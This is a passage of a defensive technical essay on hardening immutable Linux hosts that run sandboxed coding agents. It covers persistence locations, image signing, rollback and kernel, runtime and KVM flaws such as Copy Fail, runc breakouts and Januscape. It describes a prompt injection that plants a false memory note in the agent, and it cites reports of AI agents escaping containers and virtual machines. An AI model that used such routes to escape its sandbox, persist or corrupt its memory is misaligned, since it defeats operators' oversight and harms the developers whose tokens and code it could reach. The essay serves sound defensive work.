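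| Read the system's settings through its control socket | Ordinary container with access to the socket | Refused | SELinux |
| Delete part of a stored container image | Root in a privileged container | Refused | SELinux |
| Write to the host's /etc | Container with the host's /etc attached | Refused | SELinux |
| Switch SELinux off, or stop it enforcing its rules | Escaped from a privileged container | Refused | The way AWS compiled the kernel |

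AWS describes a further case, in which lockdown refuses an unsigned kernel module, but does not demonstrate it.

SELinux stopped three of the five attempts, and the verified image stopped one. In that attempt, the engineers also emptied the page cache to make the kernel read from the damaged disk again. The outage lasted until Amazon's cloud replaced the machine.

According to the log, SELinux refused the attempted write to /etc. AWS presents the attempt as an example of temporary storage, because Bottlerocket keeps /etc in memory and rebuilds it at every start. But temporary storage alone would have allowed the change and erased it at the next restart.

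In these demonstrations, the vendor tested its own product with attempts it chose itself, and none of them exploits a kernel flaw. The demonstrations also leave out the most dangerous starting position, which is control of the admin container. SELinux only logs what that container does, so it would not have blocked an attacker there.

### Comparisons under attack

Few controlled experiments compare conventional and immutable hosts under attack. Abokhdair and Rajab (2026) found none that tested read-only root file systems against persistent malware, and set out to provide such a comparison in *A study on the effectiveness of read-only root filesystems*. They tried to write a file 20 times, ten times in a writable environment and ten in a read-only one. All ten writes to the temporary directory /tmp succeeded, five in each environment. The other ten writes were to /etc, where the five in the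 writable environment succeeded and the five in the read-only one failed.

The experiment is weak evidence about an immutable host, even though its numbers look decisive. The read-only environment was a Docker container on a Windows computer, and the researchers wrote harmless files instead of running malware. Five writes to the same directory under different names amount to one test repeated five times. Persistence is also hard to judge, because "restarting" meant launching a new container, which would normally not contain a file written in the old one.

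The most important difference is that the container's /etc was read-only, while the example machine's is writable. The same five writes, made as root on that machine, would have succeeded, and the files would have survived a restart. The experiment confirms that the kernel enforces a read-only mount even against root inside a container, which was hardly in doubt. No published measurements yet show how much less often attackers achieve persistence on an immutable host.

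### Recovery: updates, rollback, reset and replacement

The evidence is better for recovery from accidents. Bottlerocket makes updates atomic (all or nothing) by writing the new image to an unused partition, which the machine switches to when it restarts. Flatcar, another system for running containers, also keeps two interchangeable partitions for /usr and mounts one read-only. If an agent restarts the machine halfway through an update, the old version is still complete.

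Guihard (2025), in *Impact of Operating Systems on Edge Device*, tested this on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, by cutting the power roughly 30% to 60% of the way through an update, several times on each of six operating systems. The two immutable systems, openSUSE MicroOS and NixOS, started normally at the first attempt, with all their services, and could begin the update again. All four conventional systems needed manual repairs to their package managers, and three of them failed to start at the first attempt. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because on Raspberry Pi OS he cut the power while the system was refreshing its package list, not installing packages. The test also measures reliability, not resistance to an attacker, who would target files that an update doesn't change.

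Rollback, which starts the previous image again, undoes a faulty update or a bad program file, but it may also bring back flaws the newer image had fixed. It doesn't restore deleted data. bootc leaves /var untouched during updates and rollbacks because going back to an older database program should not erase the records in the database.

Upgrading to a new image does not clean the configuration either, so an attacker's changes to /etc can survive it. Red Hat's guide for its enterprise Linux, *Managing file systems in image mode for RHEL*, describes a three-way merge of /etc during upgrades. The merge compares the old defaults, the new defaults and the machine's current files so that local changes carry over.

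A factory reset erases the writable state. According to systemd's *Factory Reset*, the running system only records the request in a firmware variable. Early in the next boot, before any service that an attacker might have altered can run, the system wipes and reformats the partitions that its builder marked for erasure. It can also have the firmware clear the TPM, which makes all earlier keys in that chip useless.

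This works well if the operating system and the writable files are on separate partitions, as in Poettering's design. On a standard bootc installation they share one file system, so erasing that file system would also erase the operating system. The administrator of the example machine would have to reinstall from the image server instead.

Replacing the host is the most thorough of these measures. An administrator replaces a virtual machine by deleting it and creating another from a trusted image. This is the safest course at level 4, because an attacker who controls the kernel can falsify anything the machine reports about itself. AWS suggests replacing hosts after a fixed lifetime, since that can remove an undetected attacker. On a physical machine, the administrator has to reinstall the system from outside, which does not undo any tampering with the firmware.

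None of this helps if the administrator then copies corrupted files back onto the clean machine. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) studied backups of the files that guide an agent's later behaviour: its memory, instructions and configuration. Backups that the agent's account could not alter survived the attacks and reversed every corruption tested. But somebody still has to pick a backup from before the corruption, and restoring it can discard legitimate changes made since. The paper assumed an intact kernel and an attacker with only the agent's own rights, so the result applies at levels 1 and 2. It did not test an immutable host, but the files it studied are the ones that a new system image cannot restore.

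### Poettering's five aims

In a 2025 talk in Berlin, Poettering proposed five aims for securing a Linux system: frustrate attacks, limit the exposure after a successful one, observe attacks, undo them, and track vulnerabilities. *A security model for systemd* (Brockmeier, 2025) reports how he assigned systemd's features to these aims. Verified disk images frustrate attackers and also help the administrator observe an attack, because an image that does not match its signature is a sign of tampering. Factory reset is meant to undo an attack. To limit exposure, Poettering relies largely on sandboxes around individual services, which a conventional host can also have.

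Disk images make it easier to track vulnerabilities, though Brockmeier's account does not make this connection. An image's digest identifies the exact set of programs in it. When the lab's administrator learns of a flaw in one of those programs, they can use the digests to find which of the dozen machines have the flaw in their system image.

The example machine serves these aims less well than the systems Poettering has in mind. Its read-only mount guards against mistakes and hasty attackers, but without a signature check, the administrator has little chance of noticing that somebody has replaced the image. Poettering also wants any mode for temporary changes to leave a record of its use for later investigators. For bootc's temporary layer, that would require a log that root on the machine cannot erase.

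Poettering and AWS differ on how to limit exposure. Poettering dislikes SELinux because it needs a separate policy for each service, which he considers fragile and hard to maintain, and because a confined program can still see everything around it. He would rather put each program in a separate "world" where it cannot see other programs' files. AWS's demonstrations are some evidence for SELinux, but Bottlerocket is an easy case because it runs few services and its makers write the whole policy themselves. The two approaches can also be combined. The example machine uses a container to hide the host's files and SELinux to refuse access if the container fails to hide them.

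Poettering argues that configuration and data should be changeable but code should not, and that a file system should therefore allow either writing or running programs, never both. On the example machine, /usr follows this rule, but the agent's state directory cannot, because a coding agent has to run the code it writes there.

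## The files that stay writable

A computer needs writable files to keep logs, store its hostname and save the code an agent writes. Immutable systems therefore put what all machines have in common into the system image and leave the rest writable. To survive a restart, an attacker needs a file that the machine will run or read as configuration afterward. Most of the traditional places for such files are writable.

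The table covers the example machine. Its reinstallation column applies when the administrator installs a fresh image, keeps /var (which includes the home directories) and takes /etc from that image.

| Writable state | Lowest level that can change it | Survives a restart | Survives an image update | Survives a reinstallation that keeps data | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System configuration in /etc | 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Rebuild /etc at every start, or compare it with the defaults |
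| Other services' data in /var | 3, or the account that owns the data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Restore a backup from before the intrusion |
| The agent's container images | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Delete them and download them again by digest |
| Shell startup files and user services in the agent's home | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recreate the home directory |
| The agent's settings, memory, plug-ins and project files | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Make settings and plug-ins read-only; back up the rest out of the agent's reach |
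| System extensions | 3 | Yes, if activation at boot is on | Usually, though a version check can reject them | Yes | Require signatures |

The agent's own files are the easiest to change, and changes to them survive everything in the table. Changes to /etc require root but are the only ones this kind of reinstallation removes.

### How bootc carries configuration into a new image

bootc's three-way merge of /etc lets a machine keep its own name and network settings while it still receives improved defaults from the new image. For the comparison, bootc keeps the defaults that came with the current image in /usr/etc.

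*What is an image mode 3-way merge?* (Red Hat, 2025) explains that the merge works on whole files, not line by line. If nobody has changed a file locally, the machine follows the new image, which may replace or delete it. A locally changed file stays, whatever the new image contains. Local changes remain for the life of the machine, even if the administrator switches it to an image with completely different software.

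Suppose an attacker with root weakens the remote-login settings on one of the lab's twelve machines. The administrator, who has not noticed, tightens the same file in the next image. The other eleven machines adopt the stricter settings, but the compromised one keeps the attacker's because the merge cannot distinguish a malicious edit from a legitimate local one. A service definition that the attacker adds to /etc also stays, since neither set of defaults contains a file of that name.

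Legitimate changes can also cause problems. If an administrator edits the list of users with root rights by hand and later manages those rights through a new file in the image, the machine grants the rights listed in both files. Copying the default file over the edited one returns that file to the image's control.

Bottlerocket needs no merge because it rebuilds /etc at every start. According to its documentation, this gives administrators a more reliable way to change the configuration, through the system's API. The settings behind the API still have to persist, so an attacker who could change them would get the same configuration back after each restart. Bottlerocket's SELinux rules guard against this by keeping ordinary containers away from the control socket.

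bootc has an option to make /etc temporary, and AutoSD, an automotive distribution, turns it on, according to CentOS. On the example machine, the administrator would then need another source for whatever differs between machines, such as the keys by which each one identifies itself to people logging in.

### Application data and container storage

Databases, logs and caches in /var are dangerous mainly when a program treats them as code. For example, a web server may run scripts from its page directory, and a scheduler runs whatever its job list contains. An administrator can mount a data directory so that the kernel refuses to execute programs stored there. This blocks compiled programs, but an interpreter can still read a script from the directory and run it. The agent's workspace is also under /var on the example machine, so the administrator cannot apply the restriction to all of /var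 without stopping the agent's work.

Container images are a less obvious kind of writable code. Podman unpacks the agent's container image into the home directory of the account that runs it, and the hash checks on the system image do not cover those files. Code at level 2 could therefore alter the agent's own program, and later containers would start from the altered copy. The administrator can easily fix this by deleting the stored images and downloading them again by digest.

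### Home directories

Code that escapes into the agent's account can write anywhere in that account's home directory. It can edit a shell startup file, which runs whenever somebody opens a command line under the account. It can also add a user service, a program that systemd starts on the account's behalf, normally when its owner logs in. The agent's container has to start without anybody logging in, so an administrator who runs it as a user service will have turned on lingering, a setting that starts the account's services at boot. The added service would then start at boot too, with the agent's rights but outside its sandbox.

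Running the agent under a separate account limits the damage. If a developer ran it under her own account, an attacker could alter her shell's startup file and capture her administrator password the next time she typed it, moving from level 2 to level 3. On the example machine, nobody works in the agent's account. The administrator can avoid opening a shell there and can easily recreate everything in its home directory except the state directory. The file that defines the container should be kept outside that home directory, since anyone who can edit it can loosen the sandbox.

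### The agent's settings, memory, plug-ins and project files

The agent can write to its state directory without escaping the sandbox, because the sandbox leaves that directory open on purpose. Settings determine, among other things, which tools the agent may use without asking. Memory consists of notes that the agent process adds to the model's input in later sessions. Plug-ins supply extra code or instructions. Project files include source code, build scripts and, in many repositories, a file of standing instructions for coding agents.

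Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction that makes the model write a false note to memory about which package sources the developer trusts. The agent process includes that note in the model's input from then on, even if the agent never opens the page again. The prompt injection, which would otherwise end with the session, now persists at level 1. Altered project files can spread further, because the agent can upload them with its Git token, and other developers then download them.

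O'Malley's design puts all of this in a single directory, which simplifies updates and backups but gives the agent the same rights over its settings as over its notes. An agent rarely needs to change its own settings or plug-ins, so the administrator can assign those files to another account and mount them read-only in the container.

Memory and project files have to stay writable, and the best protection for them is a history that the agent cannot rewrite, such as the backups that Chen and colleagues tested. A stricter option is to delete the whole working directory after each task and keep only the code that has passed review. This also erases the agent's memory, and on long projects that loss may outweigh the added protection.

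### System extensions

An administrator sometimes needs a debugging tool that the image lacks, and building a new image takes time. For this, systemd provides system extensions, which are disk images or plain directories containing additional files for /usr or /opt. systemd combines an extension with the original directory through overlayfs, so the added files look like part of the operating system. A configuration extension does the same for /etc. The underlying system image does not change, so it still passes its hash checks.

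Extensions are normally stored in /var/lib/extensions, which root can write to. According to the manual for systemd 261.2, the machine activates every installed extension at boot if the administrator has enabled the service that does this. An extension's builder specifies which operating system and version it fits, but can also specify that it fits any. Extensions should only add files, though overlayfs also allows them to replace or remove existing ones. An attacker with root could therefore use an extension to place a false program in /usr at every boot without altering the verified image.

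Requiring signatures prevents this. An image policy lists the kinds of protection systemd will accept for a disk image: none, encryption, a dm-verity hash tree, or a hash tree with a signed root hash. The default policy for extensions accepts all four, including none. systemd's developers keep such defaults fairly open because they assume something else has already established trust in the image. The policy applies to disk images, so an administrator who tightens it should also check what happens to extensions in plain directories.

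A stricter policy is itself a setting, and Poettering (2024), answering a user's *Sysext questions*, agreed that nothing stopped somebody from activating an extension by hand under a weaker one. He described two levels of security, a configuration file and a rule enforced by the kernel, neither of which existed at the time. The configuration file arrived in systemd 259, according to *sysext.conf(5)*. For the kernel rule, Poettering had planned to have the kernel refuse to mount unprotected file systems, but systemd 261 instead added a setting that restricts the kernel to running programs from signed dm-verity file systems.

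The developers of CopperheadOS, a hardened version of Android, faced the same problem earlier. thestinger (2017), discussing CopperheadOS under *Attacking the kernel via its command line*, wrote of verified boot that "you can't improve it via settings." An attacker with root can change any setting the system stores. CopperheadOS therefore removed some of the writable state, including a cache of compiled code that Android would run with system privileges.

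The example machine doesn't need extensions, so its administrator can turn off automatic activation on the kernel command line. A signature would protect that command line in a sealed image, but not in the default one.

### Walters's argument and the case for full code integrity

In 2021 Poettering proposed a design that combined a verified operating system with an encrypted and authenticated disk. Walters (2021) objected in a comment on *Authenticated Boot and Disk Encryption on Linux* that an attacker who broke in remotely, for example through the web browser, could still leave code in all the usual places, such as shell startup files, service definitions in /etc, container storage and virtual machine images. He thought an administrator who suspected a break-in would do better to reinstall everything from trusted media than to rely on the verified part.

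Walters had stated the underlying condition two years earlier, in a discussion with Eric Biggers, a developer of fs-verity. Biggers pointed out that developers can fix a flaw in a file system, but a machine that runs modified, unauthenticated code from its disk is working as designed. No security update will therefore close this route. Walters replied that his goal was to prevent an attacker who had gained full administrator rights from regaining them automatically after a restart. He added that this assumes the system does not run unverified code from outside the image.

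Advocates of full code integrity accept the condition and try to meet it by making the kernel refuse unverified code. Advocates of the two positions debated this in a discussion of *A report from the 2022 Image-Based Linux Summit*. Walters (2022) argued that the label "locally mutable" does not clearly separate OSTree from dm-verity, since outsiders can add extensions to a dm-verity system as well. bluca (2022) replied that extensions can also carry signed hash trees, so that a single root of trust covers everything. For machines that need this protection, a method that only comes close would not be good enough.

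bluca pointed to Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), part of Linux since version 6.12, as a way to enforce the rule. Before the kernel runs a program or loads a library, IPE checks where the file comes from. A policy can allow only files that come from the initrd or a signed dm-verity partition, or that have an approved fs-verity digest. Under such a policy, even root cannot run a program downloaded to a home directory. Policies are also signed, and the kernel rejects a policy update unless its version number is higher than the current one.

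According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, IPE cannot check code that a program generates in memory while running. It also does not treat a script as a program when someone passes it to an interpreter as a file to read. A newer kernel feature lets an interpreter request a check before running the script, but each interpreter must be modified to use it. Kernel exploits are outside IPE's scope. The developers recommend IPE for devices with a fixed purpose, such as a firewall, and consider it far from suitable for general-purpose computers.

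A coding agent routinely writes and runs new programs. Containers share the host's kernel, so a strict IPE policy on the example machine would block the agent's new programs along with the attacker's. The administrator could avoid this by moving the agent into a virtual machine. The guest kernel would allow new code, while the host's kernel would run only verified programs, including the virtual machine monitor. An attacker would find it much harder to persist on the host, but the agent's files inside the virtual machine would be as exposed as before.

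IPE also has a limit with those files that its designers had no reason to consider. A false note in the agent's memory is plain text, so no check on executable code applies to it, even if every interpreter cooperates fully.

In his answer to bluca, Walters did not dispute the technical points. He thought a larger problem across the industry was that people don't update their systems at all, and that unsealed image-based systems already help by making automatic updates reliable. The two disagree largely because they have different machines in mind. For a host that runs an agent in a container, Walters's 2021 argument holds almost without qualification, because the machine's purpose is to run unverified code.

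### Trust settings for the next image

An update replaces all the verified files at once, so an attacker who controls the next image doesn't need to defeat the checks on the current one. bootc downloads the next image as a container image, and a signature policy specifies whose signature it must carry. According to Arch Linux's *containers-policy.json(5)*, programs read this policy from the user's home directory if it exists there and otherwise from /etc, both of which are writable.

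The default signature policy may already be so permissive that there is little to weaken. In the forum thread *Can't switch ublue using bootc*, a user of Fedora Silverblue 41 told bootc to enforce signatures while switching images, and the command failed because the machine's default policy accepted any image. On such a machine, anyone who controls the image server, or can point the machine at another one, can choose its next operating system. The digest comparison on the example machine does not prevent this, because it shows that an image is new but not who built it.

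An attacker with root can relax a strict policy set by the administrator. During updates, the merge treats the relaxed policy as a local change and keeps it, even when the new image contains the strict version. trackr.live's *Image-mode Linux and bootc* (2026), a practitioner's article, criticises vendors' documentation for barely covering this route.

The lab's administrator should require a signature and keep the signing key off the image server, so that breaking into the server is not enough to produce an image the machines will accept. This protects a machine that has not itself been compromised. If an attacker has root on the machine, the check has to happen outside the writable state. With a sealed image, it does, because the firmware verifies the signature on the new boot files.

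### Rollback to a version with known flaws

An attacker with root can also start the previous image, whose signature is still valid, to bring back a flaw that the newer image fixed. By then, a description of the flaw may be public. According to Red Hat, the merge applies only to upgrades and switches, while a rollback starts the previous system with its own copy of /etc. If the administrator has withdrawn somebody's root rights since the upgrade, that copy still grants them.

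Android's rollback protection ensures that devices only move to newer versions, according to Android documentation quoted in Kicksecure's *Verified Boot*. The device records the lowest version it will accept in storage that an attacker cannot easily rewrite. Server administrators are reluctant to give up the option of returning to an older version. Walters explained in 2021 that Fedora CoreOS did not authenticate its images, because he wanted to be able to return a single machine to an older kernel after a faulty update.

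As a workable compromise, the administrator can keep the previous image until the new one has run well for a few days, then delete it from the machines. If the old image contains a serious flaw, the administrator also deletes it from the image server. trackr.live finds bootc's default protection against rollback weak and recommends an alert whenever the pending or rollback image changes without a planned update.

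### Reinstalling the example machine

Suppose the administrator finds that somebody had root on the example machine for an unknown number of days. She reinstalls it from the image server and restores only the agent's state directory, so the agent can continue its projects.

| Item after the reinstallation | Trustworthy? | What the administrator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel and system programs | Yes, if the image server and installation media are sound | Compare the image's digest with a record kept elsewhere |
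| /etc | Yes | Do not copy old files back without reading them |
| The rest of the agent's home, including startup files and user services | Yes, because it is new | Leave the old one behind |
| The agent's container image | As trustworthy as its publisher | Download it again by digest |
| The agent's settings | No | Replace them with a reviewed copy |
| Plug-ins | No | Install them again from their source |
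| Memory | No | Restore a version from before the break-in, or start empty |
| Project files | No | Compare them with a copy the agent's token could not change |
| API key and Git token | No | Revoke them and issue new ones |
| Firmware | Unknown | Check it separately if the attacker may have reached it |

A developer's own clone from before the break-in is a better reference for checking the project files than the repository on the hosting service, because the attacker had the Git token and may have changed that repository too.

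If the attacker had stayed at level 1, the reinstallation would have achieved almost nothing. It would have replaced the programs, configuration and startup files, which the attacker could not reach, and preserved the state directory, the only directory the attacker could reach. The administrator therefore has to decide what to do about the state directory before deciding whether to reinstall the host.

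### Monitoring the locations that matter

On a conventional server, installers and administrators change files all over the disk, so a malicious change is hard to spot. An immutable host has far fewer places to watch. When a Red Hat engineer compared /etc on a test machine with its defaults, only 14 entries differed, few enough for an administrator to read through. Six of them were the machine's login key files.

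The files most worth watching on the example machine are these:

- in /etc, the definitions of services and scheduled jobs, the remote-login settings and the list of accounts with root rights
- the signature policy and the settings that determine where images come from
- the directories for system and configuration extensions
- user services and shell startup files in the agent's home

trackr.live recommends recording each write as it happens, along with the program responsible, instead of comparing hashes on a schedule. Few programs have a legitimate reason to write to these places, so any other writer deserves investigation. The article reports fewer than ten events a day per machine in quiet periods and several hundred during an upgrade. It advises filtering out the upgrade's events by the program that caused them, not by the time of day, because upgrades start at slightly different times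 on different machines. The article gives no data behind these figures, so an administrator should treat them as one practitioner's experience.

Extensions can evade older monitoring tools. *Hardening Immutable Linux*, from the same site, points out that a tool checking known files in /usr finds nothing wrong if an extension only adds new ones. A tool that watches the underlying /etc directory may miss files that a configuration extension places on top of it. The article suggests logging every extension activation and matching it to a planned change.

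An attacker with root can turn off this monitoring or falsify later entries, so the machine should send its records to another computer immediately. Recording every write helps little in the agent's state directory, because the agent constantly creates and changes files there. The administrator can instead watch that directory's settings and plug-ins, which should rarely change, and compare the memory and project files in successive backups.

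## Flaws in the kernel, the container runtime and the virtual machine monitor

A kernel flaw can let an attacker change what a verified program does without changing any file on the disk. An administrator can find an edited startup file or an added service by checking the disk, but would not find this change there.

### One kernel beneath every check

The kernel enforces read-only mounts, hash checks, SELinux and containers, and it is a single program with access to all the machine's memory. A bug in a part of the kernel that has little to do with files can therefore defeat all these protections at once.

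An agent's commands can reach much of the kernel through system calls. Linux has more than 300 of these, and some lead into large subsystems that few people use. Container software blocks some calls with seccomp, a kernel feature that filters them, but a coding agent needs most of the common ones to compile and run software.

The most important subsystem here is the page cache, where the kernel keeps one copy of a file for the whole machine. If a root service and a program in the agent's account use the same library, both run it from the same memory. When a program writes to a file in the normal way, the kernel first changes the cached copy and marks it "dirty", meaning that it differs from the disk, then writes the change to the disk later.

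### Copy Fail

On 29 April 2026 the security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw in the Linux kernel. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), Theori researcher Taeyang Lee found it with help from the company's AI-based code analysis tool. The flaw dated from 2017 and was in the interface that ordinary programs use to ask the kernel to encrypt data. It let an unprivileged process change the cached copy of any file it could read, a few bytes at a time.

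Copy Fail was a logic flaw in the kernel, and exploiting it did not depend on timing, so attacks worked reliably. Theori published a short demonstration program with the disclosure. Two days later the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, according to a timeline by the blogger REinject.

A read-only mount did not stop the change in Copy Fail. The kernel checks a file's permissions and mount when a program tries to write to the file, but the attacker requested an encryption operation instead, and the kernel put data in the wrong place.

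A hash check at read time did not help either, because the attacker changed the cached copy after dm-verity or fs-verity had verified it. The kernel did not mark the altered copy as dirty, so it never wrote the change to the disk, where every block still matched the hash tree. A policy that allows only programs from a verified partition would also have let the altered program run, because it came from that partition.

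Suppose code has escaped into the agent's account on the example machine (level 2). It can read almost every program in /usr, including setuid programs, which run with their owner's rights, usually root's, no matter who starts them. On an unpatched kernel, the code can alter the cached copy of a setuid program and become root (level 3) as easily as on the conventional server beside it. A sealed image with a complete chain of signatures would not prevent this.

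The route from inside the sandbox (level 1) is narrower on this machine. The agent's container can read the files in its own image and in the state directory, and no root service on the host runs programs from either place. But if the administrator mounts a host directory into the container, even read-only, the attacker could also alter that directory's files in memory. A shared folder of tools that root also uses would be enough to let the attacker move from level 1 to level 3.

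### What a restart removes

Restarting an immutable host clears the page cache and so restores its programs, provided the attacker did nothing else with root access.

An attacker would seldom stop at altering the program. While the altered program gave root access, the attacker could also have copied the API key and the Git token, added a service definition to /etc, or relaxed the signature policy for the next image. The restart undoes none of this. If the kernel is still unpatched, code the attacker left in the agent's home directory can also exploit the flaw again after each restart.

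Restarting the machine removes traces of the attack, as SUSE warned in its response to Copy Fail. The flaw affected SUSE's immutable systems, SL Micro and Leap Micro, as well as its conventional ones. SUSE also warned that file checksums would detect nothing, which is slightly too strong. An ordinary scanner also reads files through the page cache, so it could notice an alteration that was still in memory. But attackers need the altered copy only until they become root, so a daily scan would probably miss it.

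An administrator who suspects an attack of this kind should save a copy of the machine's memory before restarting it. Records that the machine has already sent to another computer may be the only other evidence.

### The Talos advisory and its maker's reply

Talos is a good test of how much an immutable design helps, because it has no shell and no user logins. On 7 May 2026 an advisory listed every version before 1.12.7 as vulnerable. According to GitLab's copy of the advisory, *GHSA-m38g-vww2-mvgx* (2026), anyone who could start an ordinary pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together) on a worker node could become root on that node and read its files and secrets, without any special Kubernetes permission.

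Sidero Labs, which makes Talos, played down the danger in Sidero Labs' *Exploit Fail*, where it claimed that Copy Fail "barely scratches" the system. It gave several reasons:

- The host has no setuid programs, which the published demonstration relied on.
- By default, Talos does not run users' workloads on control-plane nodes, the machines that manage the cluster and hold its most valuable keys.
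- An attacker first has to compromise a workload in the cluster.
- Two releases with a repaired kernel were available before the disclosure.

The absence of setuid programs blocks one way of becoming root, but a published attack on Kubernetes used another. Containers on the same node can share cached files, and some of them run with high privileges on the host, such as the one that handles a cluster's network traffic. Sidero Labs concedes that the problem affects any container with such privileges and that "there's no way to mitigate all of them." A cluster needs several of these containers to work, so the advisory is right that a node could be fully compromised.

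Separating control-plane nodes from worker nodes is a better argument. An attacker who takes over a worker node gets that node's secrets and can interfere with the other workloads there, but does not directly get the keys to the whole cluster. This protection comes from the way Kubernetes distributes its work, so a conventional operating system could have it too. It also requires enough machines, because an administrator with a single node has to run everything on it.

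Having to compromise a workload first is only a small obstacle to an attacker when the machine runs a coding agent. The agent installs strangers' packages and reads strangers' text, so a defender has to assume that hostile code will sometimes run in its container. Sidero Labs' reasoning is more convincing for a company that runs only its own tested software.

The claim about the releases is accurate. Sidero Labs' *Talos 1.12.7 (2026-04-24)* (2026) and *Talos 1.13.0 (2026-04-27)* (2026) list the same newer kernel, and both came out before 29 April. The releases protected only the machines whose administrators had already installed them, and those administrators had no public warning that the update was urgent.

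The two accounts mostly agree on the facts. The advisory describes the worst that could happen on one worker node, while Sidero Labs emphasises how few ways there were to cause it and how far the damage would spread. The advisory is the better guide for an agent host.

### Dirty Pipe and the flaws that followed Copy Fail

In March 2022 Max Kellermann reported an earlier flaw of this class, Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847), which also let an unprivileged user change the cached copies of files that the user could only read. Red Hat's *RHSB-2022-002 Dirty Pipe* (2022) lists ordinary permissions, SELinux and read-only mounts among the protections that did not prevent such changes. Red Hat found that the known attacks did not work on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, although it contained the underlying mistake.

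Dirty Pipe's changes could also reach the disk if the kernel later wrote the altered data out. A dm-verity partition accepts no writes, so there the change would stay in memory. On a file system protected with fs-verity, the altered block would no longer match its hash, and the next attempt to read it from disk would fail. The hash check would not prevent the original attack, but it could stop the altered program from running after a restart.

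More kernel flaws followed Copy Fail within days. AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026), published on 7 May, covers related flaws in the kernel's networking code. By 13 May, Amazon was tracking another, called Fragnesia. Fixing one flaw often leads researchers to examine similar code, so an administrator who has just installed an urgent kernel update should expect to install another soon.

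Dirty Frag also exposed a drawback of rootless containers. According to Amazon, a system was exposed partly because it let unprivileged users create user namespaces, which rootless containers need. A program that is "root" inside such a namespace can use parts of the kernel that are otherwise closed to ordinary accounts, and those parts may contain flaws too. On balance, rootless containers are still safer for an agent because they greatly reduce what most container escapes can achieve. But an administrator cannot follow the common advice to turn off unprivileged user namespaces without breaking the agent's sandbox.

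### Flaws in the container runtime

The container runtime sets up a container's restricted view of the machine and then starts the first process in it. Docker and Kubernetes normally use a runtime called runc. It often runs as root on the host and must handle files that the container's creator may have prepared, so a mistake during set-up can let the creator influence a privileged program.

*runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) disclosed three such mistakes on 5 November 2025. In each, a malicious container configuration could make runc give the container access to kernel settings it should not have been able to reach. An attacker could then crash the host or take full control of it. Two of the flaws affected every known version of runc. The developers fixed the flaws with more than 20 patches, released in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3.

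An immutable system would not have prevented these escapes. The runc program was in the read-only image and remained unchanged. The settings at risk appear as files, but the kernel generates them in memory, so they are not part of the image and no hash tree covers them.

SELinux's default policy should have stopped one of the three flaws, and the usual AppArmor profile another. The third let an attacker bypass both systems, so neither was reliable against the three together. User namespaces stopped two of the flaws as long as the host's root account was not mapped into the container. For the remaining flaw, Sarai recommended rootless containers, in which the runtime has too few rights to make most of the unwanted writes. The developers of LXC, another container system, go further by treating containers without user namespaces as fundamentally insecure and not counting escapes from them as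 security flaws.

The example machine's rootless design would therefore have limited the damage. Fedora's Podman normally uses a different runtime, crun, but Sarai reported similar flaws in it and in a third runtime, youki.

The attack also required somebody to start or build a container from hostile files. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) concludes that the risk is much lower for organisations that use only vetted images. Coding agents make that condition hard to meet, because testing a pull request may include building a container from the pull request's own build file. An agent that builds containers should do so inside its sandbox, not through a container service that runs as root on the host. CNCF warns that an escape on a Kubernetes node could expose the program that manages all the node's pods and might lead to control of the cluster.

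Runtime flaws continue to appear. AWS's *Issue with containerd CRI Plugin* (June 2026) described five flaws in containerd, a program that manages containers on Bottlerocket and many Kubernetes systems.

### Virtual machines and Januscape

In a virtual machine, an attack like Copy Fail affects only the guest kernel and its page cache. The CERT Coordination Center confirms that Copy Fail cannot be used directly to escape from a virtual machine or a microVM. A forum post titled *Dirty Frag* describes one person's small, informal test of the related flaw in a microVM managed by Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor of about 50,000 lines of code. The tester had full privileges inside the guest, and the guest kernel was unpatched. The attack succeeded in the guest, but every attempt to reach the host failed, which agrees with CERT's analysis.

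The host still has to run the virtual machine. On Linux, a virtual machine monitor, which is an ordinary program, provides simulated disks and network cards. KVM, which is part of the host's kernel, manages the guest's use of the processor and memory. A flaw in the monitor may give an attacker the monitor's rights on the host, while a flaw in KVM can lead directly to level 4.

Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), disclosed on 6 July 2026, was a flaw in KVM. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* classifies it as a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. It had been in the kernel since 2010 and affected both Intel and AMD machines. An attacker needed root inside the guest and access to nested virtualisation, the feature that lets a virtual machine run other virtual machines. The agent may well have root in its guest, since developers often assume that the virtual machine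 makes this harmless.

Accounts of the severity differ. Cozystack, a project that runs virtual machines on Talos, refers to a working exploit in its *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) and warns that an attacker could take over a node and then the cluster. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, says more cautiously that the published program crashes the host and that some reports claim a full exploit exists. Even the crash would stop every other virtual machine on the host, so both accounts justify an urgent response.

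Cozystack runs each virtual machine inside an unprivileged container with seccomp and SELinux, but these extra restrictions did not stop Januscape, because the guest reached the flaw through KVM functions that every virtual machine has to use. Turning off nested virtualisation blocked the attack, and most agents would not need that feature.

An agent in the example machine's rootless container could not have used Januscape because, as Arnold explains, unprivileged containers lack the permissions to start virtual machines with KVM. An administrator who had moved the agent into a virtual machine because of Copy Fail would have removed one route to the host but opened another if nested virtualisation was on. The move is usually still worthwhile, because KVM exposes much less code to a guest than the whole kernel exposes to a container. But flaws that let a guest escape KVM are not as rare as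 they once seemed. A month before Januscape, the same researcher had published the first public escape from KVM on Arm processors, according to The Hacker News (2026).

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) presents public tests of models' ability to escape from containers. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that agents with strong hacking skills repeatedly escaped from ordinary virtual machines, and that a microVM contained them better but not completely.

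### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

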